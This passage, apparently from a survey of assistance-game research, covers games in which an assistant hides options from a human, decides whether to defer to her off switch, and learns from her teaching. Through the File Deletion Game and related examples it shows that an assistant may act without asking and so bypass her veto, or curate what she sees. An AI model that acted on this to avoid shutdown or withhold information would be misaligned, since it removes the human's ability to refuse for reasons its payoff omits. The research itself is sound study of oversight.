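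Her chance of picking a visible product is proportional to exp(βh), where h is the attribute she sees. A larger β here means a more reliable human, the opposite of its meaning in the off-switch formula. If two products differ by 0.1 in h, she picks the one with the higher h by odds of about 22,000 to 1 at β = 100, 2.7 to 1 at β = 10, and 1.1 to 1 at β = 1.

The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting an attribute it hasn't seen as 0.5. It doesn't know what the human sees, so from its point of view she is equally likely to pick any visible product. It therefore does best by maximizing the average value of the visible products.

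Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. In one experiment, the assistant saw two attributes and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01 the human chose almost at random, and the assistant did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As β rose and her choices became more reliable, hiding some products still helped, but hiding too many did more harm than good. In the other experiment, they varied what the assistant could see. When it saw nothing, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff, in line with Theorem 4.2. It gained more from hiding products as it saw more, up to a limit.

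At the two extremes of β, simple probability gives the exact averages:

| Human | Attributes the assistant sees | 0 hidden | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 2 | 1.000 | 1.052 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.208 |
| always picks the highest h | 0 | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| always picks the highest h | 2 | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
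| always picks the highest h | 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 |

With a reliable human and two observed attributes, hiding the best number of products gains only about 0.02. With all five observed, it gains 0.083. If the assistant could instead tell her all five attributes and she picked the product with the highest sum, they would average 1.477, a gain of 0.144. Hiding a fixed number of products therefore achieves a little over half the gain from telling her the attributes.

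The direction of these effects is plausible, but the best number of products to hide depends on how the game is built. If the assistant's attribute counted more than twice as much as the human's and it saw all five, it would do best to hide four products even from a perfectly reliable human. The assistant is also restricted to hiding a fixed number of products, and one that could vary the number would do at least as well and might do better. When the assistant has seen only two of the attributes, a product it looked at and left visible is probably better than average. A human playing her best response would favour that product, but the simulated human ignores this clue. Emmons and colleagues call for tests in other games and with real people.

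The first sweep also mixes two motives, because at low β the assistant both compensates for the human's errors and passes on what it knows. The paper studies her errors separately, along with another motive for interference, learning what she wants.

### Information in other games

Economists had long known that information can do harm when several people are involved. In one example, two players guess the colour of a face-down card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names whichever colour the first did not, and each expects $3. If both see the card first, both name its true colour and each gets $2, so the information leaves them both worse off.

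In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied how an outsider, the "maven", could exploit such effects. The maven knows something relevant to a game he isn't playing. They asked which outcomes he could make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. Like the assistant, the maven influences people through what they know, but his interests need not match theirs.

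*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, players with the better information can reach one combination of payoffs that is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. Blackwell's comparison for a single decision-maker is a special case. The card game fails the condition because each player's best outcome leaves the other with nothing. Games with a shared reward always satisfy it because whatever is best for one player is best for the other.

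The result compares equilibria under coarse information with the *best* equilibrium under fine information. Players with better information can still be stuck in a worse equilibrium. For example, the researcher may have resolved never to launch, so the assistant never turns logging on.

In Bassan and colleagues' games, the players move once, at the same time, and their information comes from outside the game. Lehrer and colleagues kept that set-up in 2010 when they extended the analysis to other kinds of equilibrium. In a POAG, one player's action can determine what the other observes, so hiding something can itself convey information. Theorem 4.7 extends the reassuring result to this setting, provided we judge the assistant's policy as a whole.

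An assistant also has reason to be selective when an opponent is listening. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that wants to help a defender against an attacker, where both trust what it reveals. In some of these games, the AI could help by informing the defender privately but can't help at all if the attacker hears the same advice. In others, revealing part of what it knows helps the defender as much as possible, and revealing everything helps less.

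The second case can arise even in a small example. An attacker hits one of two servers, and a company loses 1 if that server holds its data. The company loses another 1 if it installs the wrong one of two patches. The attacker gains whatever the company loses. Only the AI knows the right server and the right patch, and anything it announces reaches both sides. If the AI stays silent, the company expects to lose 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it announces both facts, the company installs the right patch, the attacker hits the right server, and the loss is still 1. If it announces only the patch, the expected loss falls to 1/2. This AI can say whatever it likes and hides the server's identity because the attacker would hear it, unlike the assistant with the version list, which hides things because it has no other way to communicate.

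Recent work on assistance games has only begun to give the assistant private knowledge. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human privately knows her preferences and the AI privately knows a fact that doesn't change during the game. At each step the AI either carries out a proposed action or asks her about it. If she oversees the action, her correction depends on what she then believes about the AI's private fact. She updates that belief after seeing whether the AI asks and what happens next. The AI can therefore inform her by asking, without editing anything she sees.

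Even if an optimal pair of policies exists, a person and an assistant may not find it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the two players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible when averaged over the rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The paper leaves the case where the assistant also has private information to future work, so its guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that has to learn which entries to remove from a list.

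## Does a better-informed human make the assistant defer more?

An assistant may want a person to know everything relevant to a decision without wanting her to make it. When the assistant has read the installation log and the researcher hasn't, it can tell her what it saw or act on it itself, and either option gives the pair a utility of 7. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis on assistance games, therefore separates the problem of whether the assistant interferes with what she sees from the problem of whether it lets her switch it off.

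Garber and colleagues show that informing the human makes the assistant defer more when one player knows everything the other knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the assistant may not defer more, even though a better-informed human is a better judge of what it proposes.

### The File Deletion Game

The partially observable off-switch game, or PO-OSG, keeps the moves of the original off-switch game but no longer assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Chance first picks a state S, and each player privately observes something about it. After they move, both receive uₐ(S) if the action went ahead and uₒ(S) if it didn't.

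The game has one round, asking the person carries no penalty, and both players know the rules. An assistant that acts at once has in effect disabled its off switch, because she can no longer stop it.

Garber and colleagues' main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

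| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, but modern code crashes a computer that runs 1.0.

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs anything. On version 1.0, approval is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Their average payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

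The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses if she has version 1.0 and approves if she has 2.0. Their average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can achieve. Bypassing her changes the outcome only when she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy. In that case she would have refused code that was fine, because for all she knew it might crash her computer.

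So the assistant takes the decision away from a perfectly rational human half the time, even though they have exactly the same goal. Her input still helps, since they would average only 1/2 if the assistant decided everything alone. But neither player can see what the other sees, and the assistant uses its own knowledge in the cases where her approval rule does badly. If it could tell her the code type and leave the choice to her, the code would run only where it works, and they would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

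### What a request for approval tells her

A human who knows the assistant's plan learns something when it defers to her. In the File Deletion Game, she can deduce that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore describe deferral as implicit communication, which can convey one bit of what the assistant knows.

In that game the bit makes no difference, since she would refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0 without it. It matters in another of their examples, retold here with coins. She sees one fair coin and the assistant sees another. The action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Seeing only her own coin, she would approve every time, for an average of 1/2. In one of the two best plans, the assistant acts at once when its coin shows heads and asks her when it shows tails. She can then infer from a request that the assistant has tails, so she approves if she has heads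 and refuses if tails. This plan averages (−1 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 3/4.

The gain disappears if she doesn't infer from the assistant's asking that something is wrong. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is about to collapse, but its supervisor can't tell from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. Her expected payoff from letting the robot proceed is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it proceed even if it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. When the shelf is bad, a robot that expects her to approve therefore doesn't ask and pulls the shelf down, even though its sensors show the danger and it shares her interest in preventing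 the collapse.

If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she halts it, and the pair loses 100 instead of 840. The robot is only 50% sure that her preferences are the ones just described. Even if we assume that asking has no benefit when they aren't, it gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average over never asking.

She has to have this understanding beforehand, because in this model she decides whether she is willing to step in before she learns whether the robot has asked. If the rounds repeat, a request can also change her mind, but only from the next round on. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise treats the problem as one of signalling, and objects that the robot in an earlier game-theoretic version never learned the human's preferences.

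### When one player can be given the decision

Proposition 4.3 covers the extremes. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations *redundant* if we would learn nothing more about the state from them once we knew what the human saw. This is a looser condition than having no private information. For example, an assistant that sees a noisy copy of the human's thermometer reading has redundant observations, even though she can't work out the exact figure the assistant saw.

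If the assistant's observations are redundant, meaning it knows nothing useful that she doesn't, then some optimal policy pair has it always defer. Suppose the assistant also gets an exact copy of everything she sees. She still knows everything useful that it knows, so she can decide at least as well alone as the two of them could together, and always deferring is optimal. Removing the copy can't raise the best achievable payoff, and an assistant that always defers wasn't using it, so the same plan gets the same payoff and is still optimal. The original off-switch result is the special case in which she knows exactly what the action is worth to her, whereas here she may be quite ignorant.

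The same reasoning works in reverse. If her observations are the redundant ones, some optimal pair has the assistant never defer.

If the assistant has enough possible messages to report everything it observes, it can always defer to the human without loss. It never needs to defer if she can report everything she observes (Corollary 5.7 in the published paper, 5.6 in the preprint). In the File Deletion Game, the assistant can name the code type and let her decide, or she can name her version and let the assistant decide, and the payoff is 2 either way. When both can talk freely, the shared payoff is the same whichever of them decides.

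### Better information never lowers the payoff

More informative observations never lower the payoff of an optimal pair in a PO-OSG. Garber and colleagues state this as Theorem 4.7, applying a result from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which compares the signals that players with a shared interest might receive before a game. As with a single decision-maker, players with better signals can always add noise to them and act as before.

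With two players, though, "adding noise" needs a careful definition. In the coin example, the best plan earned 3/4. Suppose a machine reads both coins, reports to her only whether they differ, and gives the assistant no information. Someone with both original observations could work out this report but couldn't recover the coins from the report alone, so by the ordinary definition the new observations are a garbled version of the old. Yet the payoff rises to 1, because the assistant can now defer and she can approve whenever the coins differ. The report loses information about the individual coins but gives her the useful part of the assistant's observation.

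The theorem excludes such cases by allowing only *coordinated* garblings. Each player's observation gets its own noise, which can't depend on what the other player saw. Both players' noise may depend on a shared random draw, such as a coin toss that decides which kind of noise to use, as long as the draw is independent of the state.

Theorem 4.7 also states the converse, that if one set of observations is at least as good in every PO-OSG, it must be more informative. This is too strong, because a PO-OSG involves only a yes-or-no decision. Suppose there are three possible states and the assistant sees nothing. One signal identifies one of the two false states at random. Another reveals the true state half the time and is otherwise blank. The sometimes-blank signal does at least as well for every yes-or-no decision. But it isn't more informative, because the human can't use it to imitate the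 other signal when a blank gives her no state she can safely rule out. The paper's results about deference don't rely on the converse.

### Knowing more and deciding less

Payoffs, then, behave as one would hope. How often the assistant defers is another matter. Garber and colleagues change the File Deletion Game so that there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

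| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 2, she approves. If it is a 1, approval loses 3/4 on average, so she refuses. The assistant's best policy is to ask her every time, which gives the pair an average utility of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full number, she still refuses on 1.0 but approves on 1.1, where the average is (−2 + 3)/2 = 1/2. An assistant that kept asking every time would earn 7/6, which is more than before. It can earn even more, (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, by running type A code at once and asking only about type B. With the extra information, both are better off and the assistant consults her half as often.

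We can see why by adding up the value of her decisions for each type of code. When she saw one digit, asking about type A code gave a total of 3 across the three versions, against 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 for running it at once. With the full number, she approves on version 1.1 because type B code works well there. This raises the total for type B from 3 to 6, but lowers the total for type A from 3 to 1, because she can't tell which type she is approving and so also approves the one combination that loses 2. Asking about type A code is now worth less than running it at once, so the assistant stops asking about it.

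Garber and colleagues explain this more generally by noting that any pair of policies lets the action go ahead in one set of states and blocks it in the rest. Better information makes new sets achievable, and the best of them may require the assistant to defer more or less. In this game, the human and the assistant can now run the code in every state except the one that loses 5, which they couldn't do when she saw only one digit.

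It would be natural to try the opposite remedy and keep the assistant ignorant so that it relies on her. This can backfire too (Proposition 4.11). In the example that proves it, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, sometimes adding new ones. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. All six combinations are equally likely:

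| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the assistant can distinguish all three levels, it asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, novices approve and experts refuse, so all the useful repairs happen and none of the harmful ones do, for an average utility of 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average is 5/3. If it also asked when there are some or many, an expert would block the repair that lowers her utility by 1, but she would also block the one that raises it by 2. The better-informed assistant therefore asks twice as often, two thirds of the time instead of one third.

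### A channel with too few messages

Giving the assistant more messages can make it defer less, even though an assistant that can report everything may always defer. Proposition 5.8 in the published paper (5.7 in the preprint) shows this with a game in which the assistant sees one of three things. Two are rare, with probability p each, and carry high stakes. The third is common and matters less. With no channel, the assistant always defers, and the pair averages 7.5. With two possible messages, the proposed plan uses both to tell the rare cases apart. That leaves no message for the common case, so the assistant handles it alone and defers only with probability 2p, which can be as small as we like. The average rises to 9.75. With three messages, the assistant can report everything, so it goes back to always deferring, and the average rises to 10.25.

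Garber and colleagues' proof contains a numerical slip. With two messages, the assistant could also defer every time, using one message for one of the rare cases and the other for everything else. That plan also earns 9.75, so the optimal plan isn't unique and needn't involve less deference. Multiplying the smallest positive payoff in the common case by 1.5 fixes this by breaking the tie in favour of acting alone, and the rest of the argument still holds.

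Letting the human send messages can also make the assistant defer more, even though it might seem to need her approval less when she can tell it more. In the game that proves Proposition 5.9 (5.8 in the preprint), allowing her to send one bit instead of nothing raises how often the assistant defers from one time in five to two in five, and raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3. Without her message, the assistant switches itself off in several situations because it can't count on her to block the disastrous cases. Her message rules out some of those cases, which makes asking her worth the risk.

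These propositions prove only that a game with the stated property exists. Garber and colleagues ask whether such games are "natural", in the sense of arising often in the real world, and nobody has measured how often they do. The examples refute a rule like "inform the user, and the assistant will leave more to her", but they don't show that informing her usually has the reverse effect.

### Is less deference a problem?

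If the payoff really is the human's, she seems to have little reason to complain. In the three-version game, requiring the assistant to ask every time would give her a veto but cut her average payoff from 4/3 to 7/6.

Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to know when assistants avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. They also question whether the payoff, u, is the human's. In the model, u is whatever the two players act to maximise. Even the payoff function that best fits her behaviour may leave out part of what she wants, since some preferences over outcomes are hard or impossible to express in the usual formalisms. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise u may then be acting against her.

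Even a small omission from the table can mean that bypassing her leaves her worse off. Suppose she minds when code touches her files without her approval, by an amount k that the table leaves out. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant bypasses her half the time, which raises the average payoff by 3/4, so she is worse off if k exceeds 1.5. In the three-version game, bypassing her raises the average payoff by only 1/6, so she is worse off if k exceeds 1/3.

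A defender of the optimal plan can answer that k belongs in the table, and that once it is there, the assistant will ask whenever asking is worth it to her. This is correct, so the objection has force only where designers have missed something or couldn't have written it down. Garber and colleagues cite work on what reward functions can't express, but none of their games contains a preference of that kind. The case for deference here is that it provides a safeguard, because a human whom the assistant asks can refuse for reasons that its payoff function lacks.

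Real assistants also might not find the optimal plans. Even in this one-round game, deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large games. An assistant with an approximate plan might bypass her when the optimal plan is to ask.

How much payoff the pair loses by keeping her veto depends on what the assistant can tell her. In the three-version game, if the assistant names the code type with each request, it can ask every time and the pair averages 5/3, more than the 4/3 they get when it bypasses her. A designer who wants her to keep the veto therefore has good reason to work on what the assistant reports about its proposals. Telling her more about her own computer also raised the payoff, but it increased the amount the pair loses by keeping the veto.

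## How do the human and the assistant teach each other?

In CIRL, the original assistance game, the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't is θ, which determines what the human values. So the classic results about teaching in assistance games cover only the human informing the assistant about her values. Like the assistant in the earlier games, she informs the other player because she gains if that player acts on better information.

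Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an assistant watches someone act and works out which rewards would make her behaviour the best available. IRL assumes that she acts as she would if nobody were learning from her. But someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate. If she wants the robot to make the coffee from now on, she should slow down and show it these things. In CIRL the shared reward already gives her a reason to teach, so nobody has to program teaching in as a separate goal.

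### One planner for two players

To choose her actions well, she has to consider what the assistant believes about θ. The assistant has to consider what she thinks it believes, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues escape this regress by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. She looks up her own θ and does what the rule says. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every θ for which δ prescribes a different one:

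b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise,

where b is the belief about θ before her action and b′ the belief after it. This is how CIRL reduces to a planning problem for a single agent: for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same reward.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief b about θ. So each of the person's actions matters through its effects on the world and on b. She teaches when she accepts a worse effect on the world in exchange for a better effect on b.

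### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game is small enough to work out in full. The human makes two items, the assistant sees which, and then it makes a much larger batch. With p paperclips and q staples worth θp + (1 − θ)q, and each option written as (paperclips, staples), the choices are:

| Human's option | Worth | Assistant's option | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2(1 − θ) | (0, 90) | 90(1 − θ) |
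| (1, 1) | 1 | (50, 50) | 50 |
| (2, 0) | 2θ | (90, 0) | 90θ |

At the start, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant learns nothing more after her move, so it does best to act as though θ equaled the mean of its belief. It makes 90 staples if that mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose she ignores the assistant and takes whatever is worth most at once. One of each is worth 1, and two of the more valuable item are worth more, except at θ = 1/2, where all three options tie. So she makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. If the assistant sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes 90 more staples. The pair's total is 92(1 − θ) when θ is below 1/2 and 92θ when it is above.

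She can use the middle option, one of each, as a signal. If the assistant responds with 50 of each, the total value is 51 whatever θ is. That beats two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, which means θ > 41/92, and it beats two paperclips when 92θ < 51, which means θ < 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554, even though those two items are never worth more than two of the more valuable kind. At θ = 1/2, the total rises from 46 to 51. At θ = 0.49, she gives up 0.02 on her own two items, but the assistant's batch rises in value from 45.9 to 50.

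The assistant responds as she hopes. When it sees one of each, it infers that θ is in that middle range, with a mean of 1/2, so its best batch is 50 of each. When it sees two staples, it infers a mean of about 0.22 and makes 90 more, as before.

Even an assistant that runs plain IRL would respond this way, because someone ignoring the assistant would make one of each only if θ = 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that in some games, the best response to an assistant that expects expert demonstrations is not to give them, so people who know such a system well have a reason to act differently from how it assumes they will.

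Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69 if she ignores the assistant and about 69.27 if she teaches it. The gain is small because she uses the signal only about 11% of the time. An assistant that knew θ exactly would raise the average only to 69.28, so her single move conveys nearly everything about her preferences that the assistant could use.

### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation game. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid while the robot observes. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward for each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each tied to a location on the map, and θ is the list of weights. The robot estimates θ with a standard form of IRL that assumes people take better paths more often.

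One simulated human was an expert who collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The other was a teacher who chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path, since φ(τ) is how much of each feature the path collects. The second penalizes the path for differing from φ_θ, the amounts the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In the paper's illustrated example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the higher-reward one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where it is, while the teacher visits both areas.

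The test covered 500 random choices of θ and measured how well the robot had learned in three ways. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The others were the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured how much the paths implied by the estimate differed from those implied by the true θ. The teacher did better on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). On the two secondary measures, its lead was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because 3 are easier to teach.

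A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected something between random and perfect behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many values of θ that make the same path best.

The effect is large, but both demonstrators were programs, and the teacher was given the robot's learning method, which a person would have to guess.

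### When each player anticipates the other

In the grid experiment, only the human adapts. The robot still interprets her path as if she weren't teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let both players adapt, and they allow for human error. Their human picks better actions more often, and counts an action as better if it leaves the assistant with a more useful belief:

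π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴬ; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)).

Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she does aᴴ while the assistant does aᴬ and believes b. A higher β means a more reliable human. The assistant knows that she chooses this way and updates its belief accordingly:

b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴬ; θ) b(θ).

The two formulas depend on each other. Q depends on how the assistant will interpret the human's action, because that determines what it does next, and the interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues call a solution to both formulas a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, and they find it by working backwards from the last step. The human is *pedagogic* because she chooses her actions partly for what the assistant will infer from them. The assistant is *pragmatic* because it interprets her actions the way a listener interprets a remark, by reasoning about why she chose them over the alternatives.

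In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot helping her cook believes that she wants salad. She can't or won't correct it, and on her second turn she does nothing. Only salad needs chopped spinach, so a human who wanted salad and knew that the robot was watching would have chopped some. The pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, and they make it. A robot that uses standard IRL sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

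With four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the pair makes the right dish this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 1, she is too erratic for either method to help much. At β = 5, teaching more than doubles the success rate, and the pair does better than a perfectly rational human does with standard IRL.

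These figures assume that both players have settled on the same equilibrium, and there may be several. Fisac and colleagues describe a human with a blue and a red button and a robot that can fetch a blue or a red object. If both understand that the blue button means the red object, the arrangement works, and neither has a reason to change. People tend to converge on matching colours, although the equations don't favour that pairing over the other.

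### Planning a lesson efficiently

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the human, and the number of rules grows very quickly. With three actions and six possible recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, or 2,187 combinations counting the assistant's three actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that most of this search is unnecessary. The human knows θ and sees the state, so if she also knows how the assistant will respond to each of her actions, she can work out her best action.

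A Bellman update, the basic step in this kind of planning, computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. Write σ for an assistant's plan that takes action aᴬ now and follows the plan v(aᴴ) after seeing her do aᴴ. The modified update is

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) V(s′, v(aᴴ)),

where s now includes θ, the sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over her actions aᴴ. The planner no longer chooses for her, so it compares 3 actions at each step instead of 2,187 combinations, and the resulting plan is still optimal. If we replace the maximum with an average over what a fallible human might do, the same method covers her mistakes too.

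The standard method took 395 seconds to find the best plan with two ingredients and three recipes, while the modified one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, but the modified one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The shortcut works only if the human knows everything relevant. If the assistant has private information about the world, she can't compute her best action from the state, because she doesn't know the state. The planner then has to search over how she would respond to each thing she might see. So the shortcut makes it much easier to plan how she should teach the assistant, but doesn't help plan what the assistant should tell her.

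Malik and colleagues used their method to compare CIRL with standard IRL in a similar cooking game with three ingredients. The CIRL pair always made the right recipe, and the IRL pair failed up to half the time. In the simplest case, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. An IRL human picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe, and since both recipes use bread, her choice may tell the robot nothing. A CIRL human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, and the robot infers this from the missing tomatoes. Doing nothing would make no sense if she were cooking alone. (Preparing bread would seem to work equally well with a robot that expects tomatoes for soup, so this is probably one of several good conventions.)

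They also varied how the human behaved, in a game with four recipes. When she taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not. A pilot study gave some sign that real people do teach a robot they work with, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

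### Expecting a lesson that isn't there

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the assistant is wrong about whether the human is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a *literal* human, who is just going somewhere, is equally likely to take either route, while a human who is teaching would always cross the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

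Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers the chance that grass is allowed from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A robot that wrongly assumes she is literal is only too cautious. But if she is literal and grass is allowed, she still takes the pavement half the time, and a robot that assumes she is teaching then becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

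Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less harmful one, in any game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the assistant's best response to her. Let H₁ be a human who adapts to R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the assistant is R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. An assistant that takes a teacher literally comes second in this ranking, and one that takes a literal human for a teacher comes last. The differences can be zero. In the paperclip game, both assistants respond to each of her three options in the same way, so mistaking either kind of human for the other does no harm.

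They then tried the idea on demonstrations from sixty participants in an earlier study. Each participant crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step. In half the design, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and they earned a bonus for the learner's score. The assistant had to work out which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

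As the theorem predicts, the assistant that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with people who were trying to teach. But with the people who were trying to teach, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the assistant that expected teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers, the assistant that expected teaching did better, as it should. So real teachers must differ from the model of them, even though that model was among the best in cognitive science and had been fitted to the same experiment.

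Part of the explanation is that some people who are asked to teach don't. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the assistant that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's accuracy hardly changed. The literal assistant was still not more accurate, so people must have also departed from the teaching model in other ways that nobody has identified.

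A more accurate model of the human may not fix this either, because a model can predict what people do better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observed choices, three by people of one type and six by people of another. Three of the nine are an ambiguous action that both types sometimes take, and two of those three came from the second type. A model that matches every frequency in the data gives a 1/2 chance that an ambiguous action came from the second type. A worse model exaggerates how often the second type takes that action, and so gives a 2/3 chance. The worse model assigns the true types behind the three ambiguous actions a joint probability of 4/27, or about 0.15, against 1/8 for the better model. (The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the result.) The worse model does better here because its error happens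 to offset the assistant's initial assumption that the types were equally likely, when the second type made two thirds of the choices.

All this evidence comes from one set of grid puzzles, but it weakens the case for assistants that treat everything a user does as teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach instead, which may mean making them simpler. An assistant that misjudges whether the human is teaching has a wrong model of her, and other errors in its model can give it a reason to keep her uninformed.

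### Assistants that ask

An assistant can learn without waiting for a lesson. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together, a "principal" that was given the task and an assistant that wasn't. The two moved around a small grid containing ten objects of two kinds, and both earned reward when either collected the right kind. They had no channel for messages, so they could communicate only through their movements. The training rewarded only the shared result, and the task changed every round.

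In the first experiment, the principal's average reward was 4.0 alone and 4.6 with the assistant. An assistant that knew the task from the start would have brought the average to 4.9. The benefit was much larger when each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4. The principal then averaged 1.2 alone and 3.6 with the assistant, which accounted for 3.2 of that reward. The principal had learned to move just enough to show what it wanted. With an assistant that had no memory and so couldn't learn from earlier moves, the average was only 2.0.

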